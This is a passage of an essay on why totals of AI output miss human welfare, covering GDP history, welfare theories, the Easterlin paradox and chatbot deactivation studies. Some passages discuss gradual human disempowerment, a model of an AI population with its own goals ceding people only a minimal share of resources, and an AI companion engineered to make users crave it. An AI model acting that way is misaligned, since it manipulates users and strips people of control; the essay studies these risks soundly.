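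Several limits still need someone to measure them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If a limit were binding, those evaluators would need the right to publish results the company would prefer to redact, or at least to report them to a regulator. They would also need to test models before the company starts using them internally.

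## Which values does a total of AI output leave out?

Outside evaluators can catch misreported numbers, but even an accurate total of AI output would leave out much of what people care about. The economist Simon Kuznets gave a similar warning about national income in 1934, in the first US government report of its kind.

In 1932, Senator Robert La Follette called for the report that became Kuznets's *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934). According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he thought federal spending could help end the Great Depression, but that deciding where to spend the money required better data. The report added up a year's goods and services at market prices, then subtracted the materials and equipment used up in making them. By this measure, national income fell 53% between 1929 and 1932.

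He also complained to the Senate, in a passage quoted in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, that people read their own ideas of "productivity or welfare" into income estimates, whatever the estimator had assumed. They concluded, for example, that a nation with twice the income of another was twice "as well off", which he thought true only with "a host of 'ifs'". His estimates also left out unpaid work within families. So if a man starts paying an AI service for the help with his letters that his daughter used to give him, national income rises, although he has the same letters and less of her company.

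### What makes a life go well

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into three main families. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, an AI's output matters only if it changes how somebody feels, so a contract that arrives a day early has no value unless someone eventually enjoys life more or suffers less because of it.

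Desire theorists think that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Of the three theories, this is the closest to economic value. Economists came to favour it because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas they can infer preferences from people's choices and use money as a common scale. But getting what one wants isn't always a benefit. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and suffering if the user goes without. Taking it satisfies a desire every day, yet nobody has a reason to start. Similarly, an AI companion that made its users crave its messages would produce a lot of wanted output. Many desire theorists therefore give more weight to what people want for their lives as a whole, or would want if they were fully informed, neither of which can be read from sales records.

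Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. AI output can help provide these, as when an AI tutor teaches someone algebra. But the knowledge counts only if someone has it. A computer-checked proof too long for anyone to follow can show mathematicians that a theorem is true without teaching them why.

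Output is therefore at best a means to welfare on all three theories, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) says of wealth. The theories can still disagree about what a given output is worth, and better accounting can't settle that disagreement. Suppose an AI could give someone the experience of writing a great novel, without her knowing it was an illusion. A hedonist should count that as a benefit, but many desire theorists wouldn't, because she wanted to write a novel and no novel exists.

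### Who gets the money

Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so each extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Doubling an income of $10,000 then adds as much welfare as doubling an income of $1 million (ln 2, or about 0.69 units). In a dollar total, however, the second gain is 100 times as large as the first.

An extra $1 million adds 0.69 units if it goes to someone who already earns $1 million. If it is divided equally among a hundred people who earn $10,000 each, it doubles all their incomes and adds 69 units, although the dollar total rises by the same amount.

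Prices for AI work have the same bias, because they depend on what buyers can afford. If a poor family pays $5 for an AI to explain a letter from the hospital, and an investor pays $500 for one to plan a wine cellar, the plan counts for a hundred times as much as the explanation in a total based on price.

Kuznets partly dealt with this by breaking his total down by type of income. Income paid out to individuals fell 40% between 1929 and 1932, but wages in basic industries fell 60% while income from property fell only 30%. A log of AI tasks doesn't allow even that comparison, because it might show who ordered a translation but wouldn't show which translator lost a client.

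### What people are free to do

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to judging people's lives by their resources alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts his example of two people with the same resources, one of whom has a disability. She may have to spend much of her money on a wheelchair and still be unable to enter many buildings, so the same resources give her fewer options. Sen also objected to judging lives by satisfaction alone, because deprived people may cope by expecting less.

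Sen's capability approach instead focuses on what people can actually do and be. *The helicopter view* (2014), on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, quotes his definition, which refers to what a person "has reason to value doing or being". A legal right isn't enough. For example, someone with the right to vote has no real opportunity to do so if the polling station is 200 km away and she has no transport.

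A total of AI output records what people use, but not what else they could have chosen. Suppose one patient consults an AI doctor because she prefers it to a nearby clinic, and another because his clinic has closed. Each adds one consultation to the total. If more clinics close and their patients turn to the AI, the total rises even though those patients have fewer options.

### Work as a cost

The formula for adding up AI output treats every hour of human work that AI replaces as a cost saved. That is right for work people do only for the money. But suppose a pottery teacher earns $30 an hour and enjoys the job enough to do it for $10. An AI replaces her for $5 an hour, and she finds nothing else she likes as much. The school saves $25 an hour, but the teacher loses $20, the difference between her pay and the least she would have accepted, so their combined gain is only $5. If the AI had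 taken over just the paperwork she hates and left her the teaching, the wage saved would understate the gain.

Kuznets considered including people's satisfaction from their own economic activity in national income but couldn't measure it, according to "National Income" in the *Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences*, cited in Philipp Lepenies's history of GDP (Columbia University Press).

The total also leaves out the loss of skills. Kuznets subtracted the equipment the economy used up each year, but nobody subtracts the skill lawyers lose when they stop drafting contracts. Skills may disappear even before AI can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment": people and companies spend less on training for a job they expect AI to take over, which makes them need the AI sooner.

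It is harder to say whether people would miss the meaning they get from work. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points to aristocrats, monks, athletes and retired people, who fill their time without a conventional job. But it also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought people would dread an age of leisure because they had learned "to strive and not to enjoy". The people in these examples also live in a world that still needs human effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests AI could eventually become better than people even at looking after children. A parent with plenty of free time might then still find it hard to be useful.

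### An economy that needs people less

Work also gives people power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the US, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who carry out orders. People can therefore put pressure on companies and governments by striking or refusing to buy or obey, as well as by voting.

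If AI does most of the work, this pressure weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to educate its people. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company hands decisions to AI in response to its competitors doing so, and governments respond to their rivals in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which people give up control through small decisions that each save time or money, until they no longer have the skills to take it back.

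Output could keep rising in both the milder and the worse versions of this future. In the milder one, GDP grows quickly and people may live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. State payments might prevent that, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

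*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a simple model of part of this argument. People and an AI population with its own goals divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources three times as productive for people, so they need only a third as much to be as well off as before AI. The AI is most productive only if people get enough resources to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. If it took everything and did without people, it would be, say, 80% as productive.

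An AI that didn't care about people would then give them at most 20% of the resources, since giving up more would leave it worse off than working without them. With 20% of the resources at three times the productivity, people would have the equivalent of only 60% of what they had before. If the AI were only half as productive without people, it would give them up to 50%, which is more than the third they need to match what they had before. These limits don't depend on how much the AI can produce in total.

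The example assumes that people can't seriously harm the AI's interests. It also treats AI systems as one party with goals of its own. If they remain tools, the other party is whoever controls them. Mohseni cites a more hopeful economist, Robin Hanson, who thinks people could live on income from what they own as long as everyone, including AI, accepts the same law. The outcome would then depend largely on who enforces that law.

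The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", but past technologies have provoked social movements and political conflict that changed how people used them. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

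This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's power comes from, resistance has to come early, when GDP figures may give little sign that anything is wrong.

### Rare disasters and other minds

A total of completed work also leaves out risks that haven't yet led to harm. Suppose one AI system for running chemical plants is safe and adds $1 billion a year. Another adds $1.2 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $500 billion. There is a 98% chance that the dangerous system would run for twenty years without an accident, and its record would then look 20% better. If the accident did happen, any paid clean-up work by AI systems would add to the total.

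Some of those affected by AI output aren't people. If an AI helps a farmer keep 20% more hens in the same barn, the total includes the extra eggs but not what the crowding does to the hens. Most philosophers who write about welfare want a single theory that covers every being whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps some AI systems.

If AI systems have interests, a total of their output leaves those interests out. The total would be the same whether an hour of work was good or bad for the system doing it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that neglecting the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for people, partly because mass-produced minds might benefit enormously from few resources.

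### When a number replaces a value

People who care about what a set of accounts omits can still object, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes in *Value Capture* how they can lose the ability to do so. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the things they had come to do.

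Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to use that version to make decisions. Nguyen thinks numbers have an advantage because they make it easier to decide what to do and to justify the decision to others. People then stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and take values "off the rack" instead. An Ohio State University announcement of a talk by Nguyen adds that the numbers usually suit somebody else's purposes, such as a large institution's need to manage people.

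This is different from Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a goal that people still have. Suppose a library starts counting the questions its AI answers. A librarian who sees the count rise while readers leave confused can object that it no longer reflects the library's purpose. But if the library hires and promotes people by the count for ten years, its staff may come to think that answering questions is the library's purpose, and see nothing wrong when readers leave confused.

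Using a simple number doesn't always replace a person's own values. Someone who counts steps while recovering from an operation, and stops once she is well, has kept hers. The danger is greater at work, where an employee can't easily stop using the number.

### An economy with nobody in it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland without children", a society with advanced technology, some of it more intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

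According to all three theories, there is no welfare there, since nobody exists for whom anything could be good or bad. GDP could still be enormous, because it includes investment as well as consumption. AI-run companies that did nothing but build data centres for each other would add to it every year. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy moving in this direction, in which almost all activity serves AI operations rather than any purpose people care about.

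The example is a test, not a forecast. If the machines have no experiences or interests of their own, a measure that gives this society a high score isn't a measure of welfare. A total that counts only what people consume would pass the test, because it would be zero for this society. But that total would still give a high score to a country of well-fed people with no say over their lives.

### Repairing the total

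Of the values a total leaves out, distribution is the easiest to include. If welfare is the logarithm of income, a statistician can replace total income with its geometric mean, which rises by the same percentage whichever person's income doubles. If two people earn $10,000 and $1 million, giving the richer one another $100,000 raises the total by 10% and the geometric mean by 5%, while giving the poorer one another $10,000 raises the total by 1% and the geometric mean by 41%.

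Someone still has to choose how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Economists also use a steeper curve, in which welfare is minus one divided by income. On that curve, doubling the $10,000 income adds a hundred times as much welfare as doubling the $1 million one. But the statistician can publish the result for several curves and let readers choose.

Statisticians could also subtract harmful output. In 1937, Kuznets proposed removing "dis-service", including all spending on arms, from national income. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle's explanation that he lost the argument because the president would soon want a measure that didn't show military spending as a loss of output. A ministry that promotes AI might be equally unwilling to subtract AI-written scams from its total. Statisticians could also subtract lost skills, as accountants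 write off worn-out machinery, if they had an estimate of what it would cost to train people again.

Subtracting the expected loss corrects the total for a risk with a known probability and cost. The table includes this correction for the dangerous system in the chemical plants, which would otherwise add $1.2 billion a year.

| Yearly chance of a $500 billion accident | Expected value per year |
|---|---|
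| 1 in 10,000 | $1.15 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.7 billion |
| 1 in 100 | −$3.8 billion |

The safe system adds $1 billion, so the choice depends entirely on the probability of an accident that has never happened, which nobody can estimate well. If the disaster would kill everyone, there is also no sensible cost to put in the formula. It makes more sense to set a limit on acceptable risk than to put a price on it.

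Human control over the economy also needs a minimum that is kept separate from the total. Suppose a government instead valued that control at $10 trillion and added it to the total. An economy that produced $11 trillion more would then count as an improvement even if people had permanently lost all influence over it. Setting a price always implies that enough output would make up for the loss, but people who had lost control couldn't reverse the trade if they regretted it.

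A sensible limit would let people delegate decisions to AI as long as they could take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. A government could, for example, require an agency to show every year that it can still pay benefits without its AI system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which could show where such checks are most urgent. For companies, the rule would have to apply to all competitors, because a company that kept these safeguards on its own might lose business to the others.

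Sen's freedoms are partly measurable. The United Nations' Human Development Reports draw on his approach, and a government can count how many people live near a clinic or can reach a polling station. It can also guarantee a minimum level of such access, regardless of total AI output. But Sen refuses to fix a list of the freedoms that matter and wants people to decide through public reasoning. Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that even this procedure relies on assumptions about what a good life is. Turning Sen's freedoms into one number would require many more such assumptions.

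Meaning is harder to measure. In a survey, researchers can ask the pottery teacher what pay she would accept, or whether she finds her life meaningful. Her answers can't show what she would have valued if she had grown up in a world where nobody needed teachers, and someone in that world might report being content because she expected less.

The interests of AI systems are the hardest value to include in the total, because nobody knows whether they have any. Suppose a statistician gives each of a billion running copies a 1% chance of mattering as much as a person. Together they count as much as 10 million people. If the chance is 0.01%, they count as much as 100,000, and no experiment can yet show which estimate is right. The statistician would also have to guess whether the work was good or bad for the copies, so the adjustment could be positive or negative. *Sharing the World with Digital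 Minds* recommends deciding in advance what kinds of minds to build, and that at least doesn't require calculating the adjustment.

If Nguyen is right, even successfully correcting some of the total's omissions might make it harder for its users to remember the rest. It is easy to see that a crude count of tokens doesn't capture the good life. A total adjusted for inequality, harm and risk would be much more convincing.

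## Does more AI output make people better off?

A measure of output can rise with people's welfare even if it leaves out most of what they care about. GDP doesn't include health or life satisfaction, but people in rich countries live longer and report more satisfaction with their lives than people in poor ones. If AI output also rises with welfare, a government could make people better off by increasing it, even without measuring their welfare.

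### The case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a general argument that we should favour faster sustainable growth in his book *Stubborn Attachments*, which he summarizes in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Most policies help some people and harm others, and it is hard to say how much each person's interests should count. Cowen thinks the choice is easy when one option leads to a much wealthier society, because almost everyone is better off in it. For example, few people would swap Denmark today for Denmark in 1930.

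Small differences in growth also compound. Cowen calculates that two extra percentage points a year would make income after 55.5 years three times what it would otherwise have been. He sees no reason a benefit should matter much less because it arrives in 50 years, so he opposes redistribution that slows growth.

Cowen argues for growth in wealth, which he defines more broadly than GDP to include leisure and a sustainable environment. Legal briefs that cancel each other out would add nothing to wealth in this sense, so his argument doesn't support maximizing just any total of output. He also treats human rights as absolute limits on what a government may do for growth. He admits that growth may be bad for animals, and that his argument fails if progress tends to reverse itself. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College objects that if our grandchildren will be much richer anyway, we could give up a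 little growth to pay for community colleges now.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more specific case for AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Intelligence helps with almost any aim, including harmful ones, but Amodei also discusses what would limit its effect. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when nothing else changes. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a shortage of data or of patients for trials may limit how much more intelligence helps medicine.

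Suppose chemists used to design 50 plausible drugs a year and AI now designs 1,000, but hospitals can test only 20. If one in ten still works, patients get two new drugs a year, as before, despite 20 times as many designs. If AI instead chooses the 20 so well that three in ten work, patients get six. Amodei's argument is strongest for this second kind of gain, which would not show up in a count of designs.

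### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that countries with faster economic growth don't become happier faster, which suggests that growth doesn't reliably make people happier. In the modern version, given in *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but over the long run a country's income growth has no significant relation to its growth in happiness. "Happiness" here means people's own rating of their lives, usually on a ten-point scale.

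The usual explanation is that people judge their lives by comparison with others. Someone who gets a 20% raise feels richer, unless everyone they know gets one too. People also get used to what they have.

O'Connor, who wrote a 2022 study of up to 123 countries with Easterlin, notes that Nigeria's GDP more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while its average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew quickly, but its life satisfaction stagnated. Most countries became happier over long periods, but Easterlin credited full employment and welfare programmes rather than growth.

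Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers published the best-known reply in 2008. Using data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974, they found that a given percentage difference in income went with roughly the same difference in life satisfaction whether they compared people within a country, compared countries, or followed countries over time. They found no income above which the relationship stopped. Japan was a standard example of the paradox, but its survey questions had changed, and life satisfaction there had risen during periods when the questions stayed the same. The United States remained an exception.

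Defenders of the paradox answer that such studies mix up trends with business cycles. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so a short series can show it rising with GDP even if it is flat over 30 years. For the same reason, Easterlin and O'Connor put 13 formerly communist countries in a separate group, because surveys there began only after the collapse and so recorded a recovery. But this evidence is weak for either side, because Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* finds that the paradox largely disappears if one more country is put in that group, or if the data run to 2020 instead of 2019.

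Some of the dispute is about what counts as a meaningful effect. According to O'Connor, even the largest estimate in the 2022 study implies that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. By then, though, the country would be only 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. When the economist Angus Deaton compared countries in 2008, one that was 2.7 times as rich as another scored about 0.8 points higher. So the largest estimate from the paradox's defenders is about what Stevenson and Wolfers would expect. The other estimates are smaller, and O'Connor reports that the relationship was statistically insignificant in both rich and poor countries.

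At that rate, if AI added one percentage point to growth for ten years, average happiness would rise by a tenth of a point. Founders Pledge argues that such gains are very large when summed over a whole population and many years.

### Did people change, or the scale?

A newer objection is that a "7" may mean different things in different decades. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) point out that the scale runs from the worst possible life to the best possible one, and that people's idea of the best possible life improves as the world does. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 in both 1960 and 2000, but in 2000 she rated her 1960 life 5. Easterlin would say that she was equally happy both times and misremembers. Prati and Senik suggest that she may remember correctly and have raised her standard for a 7.

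They use this gap between what people said at the time and what they said later to correct American surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for errors of memory. The paradox disappears in the corrected series, where well-being rises roughly in parallel with GDP. How closely the two match depends on how people are assumed to rescale their answers.

Prati and Senik concede that nobody has been able to separate rescaling from a real adjustment in happiness, so they built their series on the assumption that rescaling is the explanation. Their best supporting evidence comes from Ukraine, where average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023, after the Russian invasion, as in 2018. It is hard to believe that Ukrainians were really as well off. If reported satisfaction can be unchanged despite a war, then a flat average over the next ten years wouldn't rule out that AI had made people better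 or worse off.

Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* calls the paradox a real challenge to Cowen's view. Cowen's partial answer is that happiness isn't the only thing that matters. He thinks a wealthier society also brings more creativity and discovery, and kinder workplaces. He accepts that, for someone who cares only about happiness, the reasons to favour more wealth become modest once people are comfortable.

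### Adjusting consumption for longer and less equal lives

Economists can also estimate welfare without asking people how happy they are. In 2016 Charles Jones and Peter Klenow published an index based on a thought experiment: how much would we have to change an American's consumption to make life in the United States as good as a random person's life in another country? In its simplest form, the calculation is:

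welfare = years of life × (value of being alive + ln consumption + value of leisure − ½ × inequality)

Consumption is the average per person, and inequality is the variance of the logarithm of consumption. Suppose people live 80 years, the part in brackets equals 5, and AI then has three effects.

| Effects of AI included | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Average consumption rises 10% | +10% |
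| Inequality also rises by 0.1 | +4.6% |
| People also live one year longer | +11.4% |

Accounting for inequality removes more than half the gain in consumption, but one extra year of life more than offsets that loss. Amodei's hopes for medicine therefore matter a great deal to the case for AI.

Jones and Klenow found that their index is closely correlated with GDP per person, which supports the growth defence, but the two measures can differ a lot for individual countries. France had 67% of American GDP per person but 92% of American welfare, because of longer lives, more leisure and less inequality. The index leaves out loneliness, freedom and meaning. It also counts time away from paid work as leisure, including the unwanted free time of the pottery teacher who loses her job to an AI.

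### What would you accept to give up AI?

GDP mostly leaves out free services. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposed valuing them by asking large numbers of people how much money they would accept to give up each service. The answers can be used to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

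Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each offer:

share who keep access = 1 / (1 + (offer/m)^β)

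This has the same form as METR's curve for time horizons. The median, m, is the offer that half of users would accept, and β sets how steeply the share who accept increases as the offer rises. The median was about $11 and the mean $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put it at $183 billion by July. The number of users had grown since March, though the value per user had fallen slightly.

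Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was only about $14 billion in 2025, so if the estimate is roughly right, most of their value to consumers goes to the users and is missing from GDP. That is good evidence for the defence of AI output, but a small group accounts for much of the total. Half of users would give up AI for a month for roughly the price of a pizza, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation counts each of those who refused at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, and the total would rise or fall with the cap.

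The offers were also hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their analysis of welfare is incomplete because it leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise.

### Paid to leave, and happier afterwards

An experiment on Facebook shows how much the methods' results can differ. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three co-authors asked users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was $100 and the mean $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives an estimated surplus of $31 billion for those four weeks.

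The researchers then took the users who would accept $102 or less to leave Facebook and paid a random group of them to do so. These people gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, although the surplus calculation implies it should have fallen. Many used Facebook less after the experiment, and the price they wanted for another four weeks away dropped by up to 14%.

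Habit could explain this result if people didn't know how they would feel without Facebook until they tried it. Or the price may reflect something a well-being survey misses, such as staying informed, which people can value without enjoying.

A third explanation is that people need the service only because everyone else uses it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with college students who used TikTok. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), users wanted an average of $55 to give it up for four weeks while others kept using it. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have it deactivated for their whole campus, themselves included. Including non-users raised that second average to $43. The most common reason students gave for using something they wished didn't exist was fear of missing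 out.

AI could create a similar trap for students or for the two sides in a lawsuit. A student who needs AI to keep up with classmates would demand money to give it up alone, even if the whole class would prefer that nobody had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about a person's own access, so their $172 billion figure doesn't separate out the value that comes from keeping up with others.

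### Chatbots and loneliness

The closest AI equivalent of the Facebook experiment appeared in November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI.

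Most participants (84%) said they used AI mainly for productivity, so they weren't looking for an artificial friend. During the break, many asked other people for help with things they would have given to the AI. A colleague may take longer than ChatGPT to explain a spreadsheet formula. A measure of time saved would count the extra time as a loss and leave out the conversation between the two people.

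The evidence isn't conclusive. The main effect on loneliness was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03), and people who know they are taking a break from technology may expect to feel better. Loneliness is also only one part of welfare, and a person could reasonably accept a little more of it to finish work on time.

In an earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Because every participant used the chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the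 cause of these changes.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The engaging voice looked better than text among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but it also led people to spend more time, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 with text. A comparison at equal time leaves out any harm from those extra minutes.

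*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika, an app designed for companionship, with people who played word games instead. After three weeks, the study found no significant overall effect on people's social lives.

Gallup's study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries is much larger but only correlational. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI hasn't completely replaced friends for most of them.

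Such a correlation could appear even if AI companions had no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and half of these use an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Then a third of the users are lonely (100 of 300), compared with 14% of the non-users (100 of 700), because lonely teenagers are more likely to use one.

### Learning and working with AI

In education, how students use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI and learning found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

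Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI chatbots affect mathematics learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Anyone who counted only correctly solved practice problems would have judged both versions a success.

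Evidence on job quality is also mixed. In a trial across 66 companies, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave randomly chosen office workers an AI tool built into their email and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours a week less on email and did less work outside normal hours. In a separate study, customer support agents with AI assistance dealt with politer customers. But in online experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues, in which more than 3,500 people did short tasks, those who moved from working with AI to working alone reported less motivation and more boredom.

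These studies cover only people who still have the job. An employer that found AI had made its staff happier would also need to consider the staff it had let go before concluding that AI had made people better off.

### Reporting welfare beside output

A company or government can best find out whether its AI output is helping anyone by randomizing access. This is getting harder, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI, but an organization that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can still choose at random who gets it first. The TikTok results suggest randomizing whole schools or teams, since a trial that gives AI to half a class can't show what happens when everyone has it.

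Researchers would also have to follow people for longer than the two to four weeks of most chatbot trials, because the outcomes take time to appear. The students in Bastani's study looked better off until the exam, and a worker's loss of skill or friends may take months to show.

An average gain in well-being can hide losses for some people. If AI raises well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for 80% of people and lowers it by 0.3 for the other 20%, the average rises by 0.02. Reporting results by group would reveal the harm, but it takes many more participants. A simple trial needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 12,600 to have the same chance in each of four equal groups. Also measuring well-being at the start would reduce these numbers.

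Governments already collect some of the necessary data. Among OECD countries, which are mostly rich, 85% of those with a national well-being framework use life satisfaction as a measure, according to Prati and Senik, and Britain encourages officials to include it when they weigh the costs and benefits of policies. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), by an expert group the secretary-general appointed, proposes 31 indicators to publish alongside GDP, according to EfD Initiative's *Beyond GDP* (2026). The economist Nora Lustig, one of the group's leaders, says in the United Nations announcement that GDP misses "non-monetary dimensions of well-being, like health, education and peace".

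If the indicators are kept separate, nobody has to decide how much output makes up for a given amount of loneliness, or hide that decision in a formula. But a national dashboard can't show what caused a change. If loneliness rises while AI use spreads, a government will need trials to find out whether AI caused it. For example, a ministry could introduce AI tutors in half its schools a year before the rest, and publish the teachers' hours saved alongside results from exams taken without AI and pupils' self-reported loneliness.
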